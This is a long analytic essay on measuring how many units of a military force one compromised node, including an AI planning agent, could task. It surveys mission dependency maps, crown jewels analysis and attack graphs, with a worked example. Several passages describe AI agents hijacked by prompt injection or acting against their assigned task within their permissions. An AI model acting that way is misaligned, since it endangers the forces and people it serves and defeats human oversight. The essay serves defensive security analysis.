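# Measuring how much of a force one compromised node could task

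## What it means for one node to task a force

In military command and control, commanders and their staffs gather information, decide what their forces should do and send them orders. Armies long did this work on separate computer systems for artillery, supplies and airspace. They are now joining those systems into shared networks, where sensors, command posts and weapons exchange data. AI agents on these networks help draft the plans. These agents are programs, usually built around a language model, that carry out tasks through software tools.

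Armies build shared networks so that one system can send orders or recommendations to many units. This ability also creates a risk. Someone who takes over a single machine may be able to send orders or recommendations that units might follow, as well as read its files or switch it off.

Security engineers and military analysts already have methods for estimating which missions stop when a server fails, how far an intruder could spread between machines, and which accounts hold rights over others. Estimating how many units one compromised system could task is a related but different problem, and it is an open question whether the existing methods can be extended to it.

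### The common data layer

The clearest public example of such a network is Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which the US Army is moving from prototype to field. Two Army divisions spent about a year trying different designs. On 22 June 2026, the Army announced one common data layer for both divisions, with the defence company Anduril in the lead and the software firms Palantir and Raft as partners (*Army and industry align on common data baseline*, 2026). According to DefenseScoop's *Army taps Anduril as lead for NGC2 common data layer baseline*, this makes Anduril's Lattice software the command-and-control backbone of NGC2 beyond the one division that had tested it.

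The data layer is one of four layers described in GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), a report from the audit office of the US Congress. A transport layer of radios and satellite links moves information between users. An infrastructure layer supplies storage and computing. The data layer gives all applications a common place to get and publish information. The application layer contains the tools that soldiers see.

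For this question, the systems being replaced matter more than who builds the replacement. Each older system served a single function such as fires, logistics or airspace management, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), and officials complained for years that drones, air defences and vehicles could not pass data to one another. This separation frustrated commanders, but it presumably also hindered intruders, because someone who broke into a supply system with no link to the guns had no electronic route to them. A common layer provides that route by design. An officer of the 4th Infantry Division told Osborn (2026), in *Army Breaks "New" Ground Connecting Weapons Systems For War*, that the shared layer is accessible from all echelons.

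This software carries orders as well as data. Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril and U.S. Army showcase next-gen command and control with NGC2*, which relies on the vendor's account, describes a live-fire exercise in which a division's targeting process ran entirely on Anduril and Palantir products "from headquarters down to the gun line". People were still part of the chain in at least some exercises. A photograph with the Army's June announcement shows soldiers of the 25th Infantry Division receiving a fire mission at a battalion fire direction center.

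GAO reports that the Army tentatively plans to field all four layers across 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, but has no detailed schedule for doing so. The Army secretary wants it done in two or three years, according to Breaking Defense's *Army picks Anduril to lead Next Gen C2 common data layer baseline* (2026). The number of nodes also keeps growing. *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software* (Ceder, 2026) reports that nine companies won contracts worth $93.6 million to build applications for the common layer. The software will keep changing after it is fielded, since the 4th Infantry Division's commander expects to "onboard and offboard applications all the time" (Walker, 2026, *Army leaders discuss operationalizing NGC2*).

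Still, an application that can read every unit's position may have no right to order any of them to move. The Army's announcements cover the shared data but not which applications may issue orders to which units. (A 2025 Army memo on the prototype's security comes closer, and is better discussed with privilege graphs.) The number of systems on the network is therefore not a measure of how many units one of them could task.

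### Nodes, tasking and compromise

A node here is any system, account or AI agent on the network that can send or receive data, such as a radio gateway, a captain's login or a planning program. Tasking means ordering a unit or machine to do something. Map overlays, stock reports and recommendations do not count as tasking, even when everyone expects the commander to follow the recommendation.

A compromised node no longer serves the people it belongs to. An intruder may have taken over the machine or stolen the account. If the node is an AI agent, an attacker may have hijacked it without breaking into anything, by planting instructions in a document or message that the agent reads (prompt injection). The agent may also be pursuing aims of its own, with no outsider involved.

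The differences between these events would matter to a police investigation, but they mostly don't matter for counting units. In *Bounded Agents*, a paper on how AI agents pass authority to one another, Muruaga (2026) considers planted content, the full takeover of one agent, and an agent that acts against its assigned task while staying within its permissions. Muruaga argues that the damage depends on what the agent is authorized to do when it goes wrong. That seems right for a measurement, because the cause of a compromise affects how likely it is and how soon anyone notices, but not how many drones would obey.

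Usage of "compromised" varies. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) treats attacks on delegated authority as a separate class and notes that they need not compromise the agent itself. An adversary can manipulate the inputs that trigger an action, or arrange for a hurried human to approve one, and the resulting action may be formally within the agent's permissions. Under the broader definition above, an agent whose actions an attacker steers counts as compromised even if its code is intact. The same paper distinguishes a cyber-defence agent that can cut machines off the network from one that only recommends doing so, and this distinction also applies to military orders.

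### A force of 40 units

This example uses an invented force of 40 units. Node C tasks 12 aircraft and node F tasks 8 artillery batteries, and a person approves the orders at both nodes. Node D tasks 10 drones with no human check. The last 10 units are companies of soldiers that obey only voice orders. A logistics database, L, tasks nothing, but the aircraft and the batteries cannot operate without it. An AI planning agent, P, can send data to C, F, D and L and holds valid credentials on D and L.

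| Node | Units it tasks | Human check | Can P send it data? | Does P hold credentials on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 12 aircraft | yes | yes | no |
| F | 8 batteries | yes | yes | no |
| D | 10 drones | no | yes | yes |
| L | none | does not apply | yes | yes |
| none (voice only) | 10 companies | yes | no | no |

Planning software roughly like P exists. Onebrief, one of the nine companies with an NGC2 application contract, advertises a planning platform that combines operational data with "agentic AI". P's credentials on a node that tasks drones are invented.

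### Failure impact, network reachability and command reach

Failure impact is how much of the mission stops if a node fails or is lost. Take L away and the aircraft and batteries stop: 20 units of 40, or 50%. Anyone ranking the nodes by what the force can least afford to lose would put L at the top of the list. Yet L can task nothing. An intruder who owned it completely could ground the aircraft but could not send one anywhere. (The intruder might plant instructions in L for P to read. That would be a further compromise, of P, and P's reach would then be the thing to count.)

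Network science has a well-developed way of scoring this kind of loss. In *Damage Maximization for Combat Network with Limited Costs*, Yu, Xiao and Cui (2022) model a force as a graph of sensors, processing centres, command nodes and weapons. They count the complete chains from a sensor through processing and command to a weapon, and measure the size of the largest connected group of nodes. The damage from an attack is one minus a weighted average of the fractions of these two measures that remain afterwards. All their attacks remove nodes, so if an intruder captured a command node and left it running, the damage score would stay at zero even while the intruder used that node to command the weapons.

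A node's network reachability is the set of other nodes it can exchange data with. P can send data to C, F and D, which together task 30 units, or 75% of the force. This figure is the easiest to obtain, since network administrators can usually read it off a diagram or a firewall's rules, but it is probably also the easiest to misread. For example, P can send C a proposed flight plan, but nothing in the set-up lets P dispatch the aircraft.

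Command reach is the share of a force's units that a given node could cause to act on its tasking. P's credentials on D let it issue orders there as a legitimate user would, and D passes orders to its drones with no human check. P's direct command reach, which requires no human approval, is therefore 10 of 40 units, or 25%. Staff at C and F might also approve what P recommends, and any units they task on its advice would form P's indirect command reach. There is a separate dispute over how much of that indirect reach to count.

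Mixing the quantities can produce a figure that looks right only by coincidence. Suppose that P's credentials on L include the right to shut the database down. A compromised P could then task the 10 drones and also stop the 20 aircraft and batteries, affecting 30 units, or 75% of the force. This happens to equal P's network reachability. A commander told only that "75% of the force is at risk" could not tell whether those units would sit idle or come under the attacker's control. The two dangers call for different precautions, since a backup copy of L would deal with the idle aircraft but do nothing about the drones.

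### Defining direct command reach

For node n at time t, the definition is a fraction:

direct command reach (n, t) = units that would accept an order from n at time t ÷ all units in the force at time t

The reach of n runs from 0 to 1 and describes what would happen if n sent orders, so it can be high even if n never sends one. An order counts as coming from n if n issues it through another node on which n holds valid rights, as P does through D. To "accept" an order is to act on it without a person having to agree first.

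Because of that last condition, the location of the human check matters. If the officer at C approves orders by pressing a button in C's own software, an intruder who controls C could press it too, and C's direct command reach would be 12 of 40, or 30%. If the officer approves on a separate device that the aircraft verify themselves, C's figure is zero. Muruaga makes the equivalent point about AI agents, that instructing a model to ask before acting is no substitute for a gate that separate infrastructure enforces. The set-up leaves the location of the check open for C and F, but this does not affect P's figure because P holds no credentials on either.

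The time of measurement matters because command rights change faster than network connections. If an administrator revokes P's credentials on D at noon, P's direct command reach immediately drops from 25% to zero, while its network reachability stays at 75% and the failure impact of L stays at 50%. The size of the force can also change. If it lost 8 aircraft, it would have 32 units, and the same 10 drones would be 31% of it.

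A single fraction doesn't show which kinds of order D can give. A drone might accept a new route from D but require a separate release before it fires, so D would have one fraction for movement and another for weapons. Whether a technically valid order carries any authority is a separate question, which depends on the types of command authority in military doctrine.

Counting every unit as one is crude, but weights can refine the count. If each drone has a combat value of 1 and every other unit has a value of 4, the force is worth 130, the drones are worth 10, and P's direct command reach falls from 25% to just under 8%. An analyst can also account for duration by multiplying each unit's weight by the share of the mission for which it would keep obeying before somebody stopped it. If operators would ground the drones after one hour of a ten-hour mission, P's figure drops below 1%. Both refinements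 are reasonable, but they let whoever picks the weights strongly influence the result, so the plain count should be reported alongside any weighted one.

### Whether a published method already computes it

No method in the open literature appears to measure command reach itself, though a classified one could exist. Searches turn up several related methods.

Some related measures count assets. *Composite Metrics for Network Security Analysis* (2020) lists a Network Compromise Percentage, the percentage of network assets that an attacker can compromise. An intruder who started from P and used its credentials would hold P, D and L. If the five named nodes are the assets, that is three of five, or 60%, but a commander could not learn anything about the drones from that figure. "Blast radius", the security term for everything a compromise can affect, has the same limitation and is less precise.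 *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorization in AI agents, applies the term to what an action can affect through network, semantic or data-flow connections, and cites graph methods that count the resources a subject can access under its permissions. Muruaga defines it more narrowly as the resources that an agent's permissions cover, minus any whose preset damage score exceeds the agent's remaining budget. Applied to P with enough budget left, this definition would return D and L, and someone would still have to record that ten drones obey D.

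Control theory offers a measure of the share of a network that one node can steer, but it can understate how much of a force that node can task. *Control centrality and hierarchical structure in complex networks* (2012) defines a single node's power over a network as the number of independent directions in which a signal entering at that node can steer the whole system. *Controlling complex policy problems* (2017) divides this by the number of nodes, N, to get a share of the network. For C and its 12 aircraft, with no loops in the diagram, a signal entering at C changes C's own state, then pushes all 12 aircraft together in fixed proportions, and has no further effect. That makes two independent directions among 13 nodes, or about 15%, even though C tasks every aircraft. The share is low because the measure depends on whether one signal could bring each aircraft to a state of its own, whereas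 C can task each aircraft separately because a real order carries an address.

The closest related work is probably Parisel (2026), *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, because it separates what an agent may do itself from what it may bring about through others. Parisel draws an arrow from one agent to another when two conditions hold. First, one agent can write to a resource that the other reads, or the two can communicate directly. Second, their permissions span enough of the organisation's hierarchy, with extra weight for sensitive areas, to pass a threshold that the security policy's owner sets. An agent's "effective autonomy" then includes the actions of every agent it can reach along the arrows. If C, F and D are treated as agents and the threshold is low, P's effective autonomy includes the tasking of all 30 units, so the method gives the same 75% as network reachability. Parisel says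 that an influence path does not imply command authority. The 75% may be acceptable as an upper bound, but it is three times too high as an estimate of direct command reach.

Nothing seems to connect the security measures, which cover only nodes and permissions, with the combat-network model, which includes weapons but only deletes them.

Five families of methods might help measure how much of a force one compromised node could task. Mission dependency maps show which tasks need which systems, and attack graphs show how an intruder could move from one foothold to the next. Privilege graphs record which accounts and machines hold rights over which others. Hazard analysis starts with an unsafe command and traces its causes, while resiliency metrics measure how far damage spreads before something limits it. People who use these methods disagree about whether network access gives any authority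 to command, whether an estimate stays valid when the links between sensors and weapons keep changing, and whether people who follow an AI system's recommendations should be counted. They also disagree about what the 2008 agent.btz infection of US military networks showed, what table-top exercises and live tests can confirm, and whether any such estimate could support a safety claim about an AI agent.

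## Mission dependency maps and crown jewels analysis

A mission dependency map links a mission to the tasks it involves, the functions those tasks use and the machines that supply the functions. Analysts use it to work out how a failure would affect the mission. US law and policy already call for such maps. If they could be extended to show how much of a force one compromised node could task, that would be easier than starting from scratch, because people already collect some of the data.

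### Why start from the mission

MITRE and RAND, two non-profit organisations that do research for the US government, argue that securing a network should start with the mission, rather than with listing each machine's weaknesses and fixing as many as the budget allows. MITRE's *Crown Jewels Analysis* bases its argument mostly on cost. Designing every machine to keep working through an attack is too expensive, so an organisation has to find the ones its mission cannot do without.

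In *Cyber Mission Thread Analysis*, Snyder, Bodine-Baron and colleagues (2022) similarly judged a complete assessment infeasible for the US Air Force, because it has many missions and even a narrowly defined one uses a vast number of complicated systems. RAND's *Ensuring U.S. Air Force Operations During Cyber Attacks Against Combat Support Systems* had also rejected a brute-force approach, because there were too many permutations to check and the systems and threats kept changing.

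Defenders can also do more harm than the attacker if they don't know what a machine is for. Schulz, Kotson and Zipkin (2015) surveyed mapping tools at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory for the Air Force in *Cyber Network Mission Dependencies*. They observe that all but the best-trained defenders react to a break-in by disconnecting the suspect machines, which cuts off every mission that relied on them. With a map, defenders could see which missions they would cut off before disconnecting a machine.

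Dependency maps suit events like the 2017 NotPetya attack. *Pulling the Thread* (Abdullah, 2025) recounts how the malware destroyed data at the shipping company Maersk and halted work across 76 ports and nearly 800 ships, at a cost of over $300 million. All the damage came from things that stopped working, not from anyone steering the ships, and a good dependency map could have predicted much of it.

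### From objectives down to machines

MITRE's version of the method is crown jewels analysis. A crown jewel is a device whose "failure—or failure to perform as intended—can cause mission failure", according to Kertzner, Carter and Hahn (2022), in *Crown Jewels Analysis (CJA) for Industrial Control Systems (ICS)*. They note that often no single person or organisation fully understands which missions depend on a device, so analysts have to interview people at several levels. Fitzpatrick (2021), in *Crown Jewels Analysis (CJA)*, sets out the procedure for hospitals worried about ransomware, and it works the same way for a military force:

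1. Senior managers name the organisation's objectives, typically three to six of them. They compare the objectives two at a time, and a standard formula turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one.
2. Managers and specialists list the operational tasks that each objective needs, typically 20 to 100.
3. Technical staff and operators list the system functions behind the tasks (25 to 125) and the cyber assets behind the functions (40 to 200). A cyber asset is a piece of hardware, software or data.
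4. For each link, the people who know the work say what would happen to the upper item (the parent) if the lower item (the child) failed. By default, a failed parent scores 95, a degraded one 70, one that needs a practised workaround 30, and an unaffected one 0.
5. Software then fails each asset in turn and follows the consequences upwards. If an asset's failure makes a major objective fail, the asset is a crown jewel.

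An analyst can read the finished map down from an objective to find everything it depends on, or up from an asset to find everything its loss would affect.

The method also produces a weighted average for each item, which is easy to confuse with impact. In Fitzpatrick's example, delivering healthcare has a weight of 0.348, and the other three objectives share the rest. Suppose losing one task prevents healthcare delivery (95) but affects no other objective, while losing another degrades all four objectives (70 each). The first task scores 0.348 × 95, or about 33, and the second scores 70. The second task's score is about twice as high, even though only losing the first makes an objective fail. Fitzpatrick warns that the weights do not show impact on their own, and says that simulating failures can reveal rarely used assets that care depends on.

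*Criticality Analysis Process Model* (Paulsen, Boyens and colleagues, 2018), written for NIST, the US standards institute, gives civilian agencies a similar procedure. The organisation first decides how it will carry out the analysis, then analyses the programme, its systems and their components. It reviews all the results together before assigning criticality levels. Paulsen and colleagues trace the idea to safety engineering, where analysts have long listed the ways a part can fail and how bad each failure would be.

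All of this rests on expert opinion, but the structure makes the opinions explicit and lets other people challenge them, which is an advantage over a commander's hunch. MITRE says Air Force, Navy and Missile Defense Agency projects have used its method for many years. That suggests customers find it useful, but comparing predicted impacts with real outages would provide stronger evidence.

### Tracing a break-in through the map

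Heinbockel, Noel and Curbo, in *Mission Dependency Modeling for Cyber Situational Awareness*, applied the approach to a NATO scenario. An administrator sees unusual activity on a command-and-control server and suspects a skilled intruder has gained persistent access. The security staff recommend disconnecting the server, but it also hosts the chat service crews use to arrange medical evacuations, and a mission is about to start nearby.

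The three built their map with SCRAM, MITRE's wider method for analysing how well systems hold up under cyber attack, which includes crown jewels analysis. The map is a graph with an entry for each mission, objective, platform, task, function and machine. Each arrow runs from an item to something it depends on and has a criticality from 0 to 100. By default an item needs everything its arrows point to, but the arrows can also show that either the primary server or its backup is enough.

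The analysts loaded the graph into CyGraph, a MITRE tool that can store a mission map and other network relationships in one database. The machines at the bottom of the map also appear in security alerts, so an alert about one of them can start a query that follows the arrows up to the mission. In the paper, the analysts ran their queries on the hand-built map. The connection to live data was due to follow in a demonstration at a NATO test site.

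One query tested the loss of the server. The command-and-control service would fail, then the shared picture of the battlefield, then the rescuers' means of locating their target. The land evacuation and the planning would be partly lost, and the paper counts the whole search-and-rescue mission as a critical failure. That last step turns a partial loss at one level into a failure at the next. This may well be prudent when lives are at stake, and Fitzpatrick describes an option for such cases that treats every degradation as a failure. But the result then depends on a rule the analysts chose as well as on the network.

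The commander can turn the server off or leave it on, and the query covers only the first option. If the server stays on, an intruder holds a command-and-control machine, and the map doesn't show which units would act on what that machine sends. The same gap appears elsewhere in the model. Planning depends on receiving the "ATO", presumably the air tasking order, which assigns missions to aircraft. The map marks the service that delivers it as a single point of failure. Someone who controlled that service might be able to change the orders, but the map records only that planning fails without them.

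### Making the maps quickly enough

Because interviews take time and an air force has many missions, Snyder and colleagues designed their method so that a team could finish analyzing a mission in no more than a few months. The team first describes the mission as a "thread" of steps without naming any systems, then adds the systems that carry out each step. It uses several tests of criticality to choose the most important areas and investigates vulnerabilities only in those. The description of the mission changes more slowly than the equipment, so the team can keep the thread and redo the part that covers systems.

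This is triage, so it can miss things. A system that looks unimportant in the first pass never gets a detailed look, and that might happen to an AI planning agent that staff could do without for a day. Snyder and colleagues don't claim to have a turnkey solution, and they recommend that the Air Force fully validate the method by applying it to a variety of missions.

They also doubt redundancy, one of the usual remedies. A spare part protects against ordinary engineering failures, but two identical servers have the same software flaws, so an attacker who can break one can probably break the other. The either-or logic in a dependency map can therefore make a mission look safer than it is.

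Another way to save time is to infer the map from data the network already produces. Schulz and colleagues compared 12 tools and found that only two could link machines to missions automatically. One, Lincoln Laboratory's PCAMM, uses staff directories and financial records to identify which projects people work on, then uses login records to identify which machines they use. The other, a commercial tool called CAMUS, also links machines to missions through people and can detect changes over time, but it does not show how vital a machine is. Another Lincoln tool, AMMO, starts with an expert's list of key machines and extends it by monitoring which other machines those key machines communicate with.

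Login records and experts miss different dependencies. The records would show a user's laptop but probably not the switches and firewalls it relies on, because people rarely log in to those. An expert might name the database she uses every day but forget the sign-on service that lets her into it. Schulz and colleagues suggest combining the two sources, with people linking missions to functions and software linking functions to machines. They also propose deliberately degrading machines during normal work to see what suffers, as Netflix does with its own servers. This is riskier for an army, because interrupting a fire mission does more harm than interrupting a film.

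The survey is from 2015, and automated mapping has advanced since. *Towards Automated Cyber Mission Modelling*, for example, describes a framework for building mission models from data with some human help. But the survey identified two problems that better software won't remove. Every tool it covered dealt with missions that run continuously or repeatedly, and none handled one-off missions that arise at short notice, as many do in war. A finished map would also be valuable to an enemy, since it lists what to attack.

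US policy calls the equivalent of a dependency map's lower tiers "mission relevant terrain-cyber", meaning the devices, links, applications and protocols that a critical asset or mission needs to work. NATO has no such agreed vocabulary, and Vasilescu (2026) notes that its cyber doctrine does not formally define "cyber key terrain". The governing US policy on protecting missions is DoD's *Mission Assurance Construct* (2018), an instruction that the department amended in 2022. A December 2021 provision, printed as a note in the US Code (2021), required the Secretary of Defense to finish mapping this terrain for the most critical assets by 1 January 2025.

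The Army was using the approach in late 2025. According to Abdullah, Army Cyber Command leads working groups every two weeks and a yearly conference where units break their missions into steps and list the components each step depends on, including outside services such as electricity and satellite links. Units then request protection for these components, and the command assigns teams to hunt for intruders or harden the networks.

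Whether the department met its deadline is less clear. Hicks, an Air Force major giving a personal view, wrote *Where's the Map?* after the department took the name Department of War, and so after the deadline. Hicks says that defenders have inventories of devices and improvised diagrams but no comprehensive picture connecting them to missions, and hopes that AI can build one and keep it current. Part of the difficulty is that a map built up from a department's own machines leaves out infrastructure owned by others. Sobb and Turnbull (2026), in *Prioritising Mission Survivability Through Defensive Cyber Operations*, cite earlier research finding that defence departments own only a fraction of the infrastructure their missions depend on.

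### The map for L and P

In the invented force of 40 units, L is the logistics database and P is the AI planning agent. The force has three objectives, which are to strike targets with aircraft and batteries, watch the area with drones, and hold ground with infantry companies. Weighting each objective by its share of the units gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. A real analysis would include the tasks and functions that link the objectives to systems such as L and P, but leaving them out doesn't change the point.

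If L fails, the aircraft and batteries cannot operate, so the strike objective fails (95). If D fails, surveillance fails (95), assuming nobody else can direct the drones. If P fails, staff go back to planning by hand, which is slower but works, so the loss of P is scored as a workaround (30) for both strike and surveillance.

| Node lost | Strike (weight 0.5) | Surveillance (0.25) | Holding ground (0.25) | Weighted score | Node's direct command reach |
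|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 95 | 0 | 0 | 47.5 | 0% |
| D | 0 | 95 | 0 | 23.75 | 25% |
| P | 30 | 30 | 0 | 22.5 | 25% |

L and D are crown jewels. P is not, and it ranks last, although whoever controls it can send ten drones wherever they like.

Redundancy makes the mismatch worse. If the force installs a second copy of D, losing the first no longer stops the drones, so D drops off the list of crown jewels. But the drones now accept commands from both machines, and an intruder who takes either one has a direct command reach of 25%.

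Even a perfect crown jewels analysis could rank P last, because it maps only what the mission needs. The drones have never needed P, so the map leaves out the fact that they would obey it. P's low rank is therefore not a scoring error that better interviews would fix.

Defenders of the maps can reasonably reply that the omission can be useful. Schulz and colleagues say that one of the main uses of a mission map is to separate the machines a mission needs from those it doesn't, so that commanders can quarantine the second group. An administrator could similarly revoke P's credentials on D if no task on the map requires them. This works only when the access is surplus. If the force bought P so that it could task drones faster than a person can, the credentials belong on the map and P keeps its access.

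### Recording false output as well as loss

The best reply to the whole objection is that analysts can map more than loss, by asking of each link what happens if the child keeps running but produces false output. For P, false output means bad orders to the drones, so surveillance fails (95). The effect on strike depends on the officers at C and F. If they catch nearly all the bad plans, strike needs only a workaround (30) and P's score is 38.75. If they let enough through to degrade the strikes (70), P's score is 58.75. If false stock records are as harmful as none, L stays at 47.5. Whether P ranks above or below L then depends on how well the officers check an AI system's work, which is disputed.

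The reply is partly right, because asking about false output can move a node like P from the bottom of the list to the top. However, the score still measures how badly the mission suffers and does not count the ten drones that would obey. Surveillance scores 95 whether the drones fly home or attack the companies on the ground.

The published methods define failure broadly enough to include false output, but they only partly provide for recording it. Kertzner and colleagues include "failure to perform as intended", and Paulsen and colleagues count "inadequate operation" as well as loss. In a sample question, Fitzpatrick asks experts what happens if a task fails or does not operate as intended, but requests one score for both cases. The worked examples are also about loss. In one, Kertzner and colleagues suppose that the operator workstations of a cooling system fail and that nobody can manage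 the control devices. A hijacked workstation would be a different problem, because an attacker could manage those devices.

The Lincoln Laboratory survey also describes two more specific MITRE techniques. Cyber Mission Impact Assessment simulates attacks with different effects and durations and estimates how each kind affects the integrity of each machine, meaning whether the machine can still be trusted. RiskMAP also covers confidentiality. Both need people to enter data by hand, which makes them better for planning a network than for monitoring one in use, according to the survey. Cyber table-top exercises, for which DoW (2026) is the US guide, produce similar estimates of mission impact.

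RAND's framework probably comes closest to addressing this problem. Snyder and colleagues state that an adversary who manipulates command and control can harm a mission without any component failing. To account for this, they recommend adding functional flow diagrams, which show what passes from one step to the next. An analyst could trace a false order through such a diagram, but the framework's published aim is to judge harm to the mission, so counting the units that would follow the order would be an extra step.

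Official definitions do not yet reflect this. The Army article quotes the department's definition of a "task critical asset" as one whose "incapacitation or destruction" would seriously weaken a mission, and P would not qualify. Yet the same article describes attacks that worked by manipulation. In 2000, an attacker in Queensland, Australia, used a functioning sewage control system to release over 750,000 gallons of raw sewage into public waterways over several weeks.

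A dependency map could count units with little new software. The graph that Heinbockel and colleagues built already includes platforms, and its arrows can carry extra properties. At present an arrow records only that one thing depends on another. An upward query from L would return 20 units and one from D would return 10, but the results would not show that L supplies its units while D commands them. Two new kinds of arrow would fix this, one for "accepts orders from", marked with whether a person must approve, and one for "holds credentials on". A query from P could then follow its credentials to D and count ten drones out of 40.

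The harder part is filling in the new arrows, because interviews about what a mission needs won't reveal every account that can issue orders. PCAMM already reads login records, which would show whether P had ever signed in to D but would miss any credentials P held and had never used.

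## Attack graphs and how far an intruder can spread

A dependency map covers what a mission uses, but an intruder can also use things that no mission needs, such as a forgotten account or a flaw in a server's software. An attack graph shows how an intruder could move step by step from one foothold to others, so it might reveal ways to reach units from P that interviews about the mission would miss.

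### The case for computing spread

People who build attack graphs argue that an organisation can work out how far an intruder could spread by using facts it can already collect. Firewall rules determine which machines can connect to which, scanners list the known flaws on each machine, and public databases describe what an attacker gains from each flaw. The usual alternative is to hire a red team to break in. In *Evaluating and Strengthening Enterprise Network Security Using Attack Graphs* (2005), Lippmann, Ingols and colleagues accept that red teams work well, but point out that they are slow and can disrupt the network. Their tool, NetSPA, built at Lincoln Laboratory, adds no traffic beyond ordinary scans.

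The location of a flaw also matters. In one example, a firewall shields a database server from the internet but lets outsiders contact a web server. An attacker who takes over the web server can then attack the database from inside. A list of each machine's flaws would include both flaws but wouldn't show that exploiting one lets an attacker reach the other.

The program needs to know which hosts exist, which can connect, and what known flaws they have. For each flaw, it also needs the preconditions (what an attacker must already have to use it) and the effects (what the attacker gains). NetSPA imports nearly all of this automatically, and only the layout of the network has to be typed in. The calculation is then simple:

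1. List what the intruder already has, such as control of P.
2. Find every attack step whose preconditions are on the list, and add its effects.
3. Repeat with the longer list until a round adds nothing new.

The final list is a "fixed point", because another round would leave it unchanged.

Suppose that node C, which tasks 12 aircraft, has a flaw P can use. In the first round, P's credentials give it D and L, and the flaw gives it C. The next round adds nothing, because P can send data to F but has no credentials or known flaw to use there. P can now task D's 10 drones and C's 12 aircraft, so its direct command reach rises from 10 units to 22, or 55% of the force. If C held credentials on F, another round could add F's 8 batteries.

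The 55% figure depends on the flaw giving P enough control of C to issue orders, and on the officer at C approving them in C's own software, not on a separate device. P's figure stays at 25% until it uses the flaw, so an analyst should report both what P can task now and what it could task by using the flaw.

The published tools trace an intruder's spread only to machines. To count units, they would need an additional rule that an intruder who can issue orders from a node gains every unit that accepts those orders without separate approval. NetSPA comes fairly close, because one graph covers every host an attacker could take from a given starting point, and administrators can assign each host a value, which could be the number of units it tasks. But if D had a backup, adding up those values would count the drones twice, so the program would need to list the units and count each one once.

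With that rule, the method could also rank repairs. Fixing C would remove 12 units from P's reach, while revoking P's credentials on D would remove 10, a comparison that a dependency map can't provide.

### Why early graphs grew too large

In early attack graphs, each point was a snapshot of the entire network, recording every relevant fact about every host. If n hosts have k yes-or-no attributes each, there are 2^(nk) possible snapshots. Ten hosts with five attributes each give 2^50, or about a million billion. An intruder could reach only some of these, but the number they can reach still grows quickly, partly because taking over the same machines in a different order produces different snapshots along the way.

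In one early experiment, analysing a network of 5 hosts with 8 exploits took two hours and produced a graph with 68,364 links. Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006) tried the same kind of tool on 10 hosts with five flaws each, and it produced a graph with 10 million links (*A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*).

In *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis*, Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik (2002) avoided the explosion by assuming that an attacker never has to give up a gain, which is called the monotonic assumption. It makes the order of the steps irrelevant, so the program can keep one growing list instead of a collection of snapshots. For ten hosts with five attributes each, the list can't exceed 50 entries. Every round except the last adds at least one entry, so the program stops within 51 rounds.

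If A is the number of attributes and E the number of possible exploits, their algorithm needs at most about A² × E steps. This polynomial grows far more slowly than 2 to the power nk. Ou and colleagues estimate that A and E could each grow with the square of the number of hosts, N, which makes the bound N⁶. They call this a very conservative estimate, and their own tool, MulVAL, reduces the growth to roughly N². For 1,000 hosts, that reduces the number of steps from a billion billion to a million.

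MulVAL stores the network's configuration as facts and attack techniques as logical rules. Under one rule, an attacker who can contact a network service with a remotely exploitable flaw can run code on the service's host. Under another, an attacker who can run code on a host can contact whatever the network lets that host contact. The resulting graph links each conclusion to the facts behind it, so an administrator can see why an attack is possible without reading through every order in which its steps could happen.

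In 2006, MulVAL could analyse a simulated network of 1,000 fully connected machines on an ordinary desktop computer, though it nearly used up the computer's 1 GB of memory. The NetSPA team ran field trials on real networks with up to 3,400 hosts and reported good scaling in simulations with more than 40,000.

### Larger computers and language models

Some researchers still build graphs from full snapshots. Li and Hale (2025), in *Attack Graph Generation on HPC Clusters*, did so for a network of 150 computers, 30 of which had a flaw. The graph had 5.9 million snapshots and 56.6 million links, and took up 13.5 GB. Two machines in a university cluster built it in a little over two minutes, but using more machines took longer because merging their results added work. If each flaw yields one gain, a monotonic list for the same network would need only 30 entries.

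Li and Hale warn that monotonic models can also overwhelm ordinary computers when the network is large. That fits MulVAL's figures, which imply that 10,000 fully connected machines would need about 100 GB if memory use grows with the square of the number of hosts. That is too much for most desktops but manageable for a server. Real networks need less because firewalls limit their connections. A lack of computing power therefore probably doesn't prevent estimates of command reach.

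Describing the attacks takes more human effort, and researchers now use language models for some of it. *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting. Towards Neuro-Symbolic Vulnerability Hunting* (2026) reports using language models to write MulVAL rules from plain-language descriptions of attacks. *CVE2AP* (2026) uses them to generate attack paths in a formal planning language.

It is less clear how far to trust the results. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) compares graphs from language models, including the developers' own model, with graphs from human experts in five exercises. In one exercise, every model found the flaw, but one left out an intermediate step on the attack path. Such an omission would matter here if the missing step were a node that tasks units.

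In *GARAGE*, Pi, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on cars. In their system, a language model uses 12,786 published flaws and 140 incident reports to propose attack paths for a given vehicle design. They ran 320 trials with eight models on four real attacks, removing each attack's own reports and the names of the vehicles so that the models couldn't just recall the answer. The models could produce high-level scenarios, but the low-level details still needed a human expert.

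The scores are less certain because a language model did the grading, and newer models may do better than the eight tested, which all date from 2025. Still, whether an intruder could task 12 aircraft depends on whether a flaw in C lets the intruder send orders or only read them, and that is the kind of low-level detail that needed an expert.

### Testing MulVAL against human attackers

A fast attack graph tool can still be wrong about which machines an intruder can take. Sommestad and Sandström (2015) compared MulVAL's predictions with the results of a two-day exercise in Sweden in *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*. They knew of no earlier test of this kind.

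Researchers monitored 199 virtual machines belonging to eight fictitious organisations. The machines ran a mix of Windows and Linux software, much of it years out of date, and scripts simulated staff who opened every attachment and clicked every link. Two teams, one from the Swedish Defence Research Agency and one from the Swedish armed forces, attacked the network using only public tools and known exploits. In 48 hours, while searching for secret keys hidden on the network, they logged 134 attempts to break in and gained full control of 40 machines.

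MulVAL received the network's configuration and the results of a commercial vulnerability scanner, Nexpose. It found 495,360 attack paths.

| MulVAL's prediction | Attackers gained full control | Attackers did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full control possible | 6 | 74 | 80 |
| Full control impossible | 34 | 85 | 119 |

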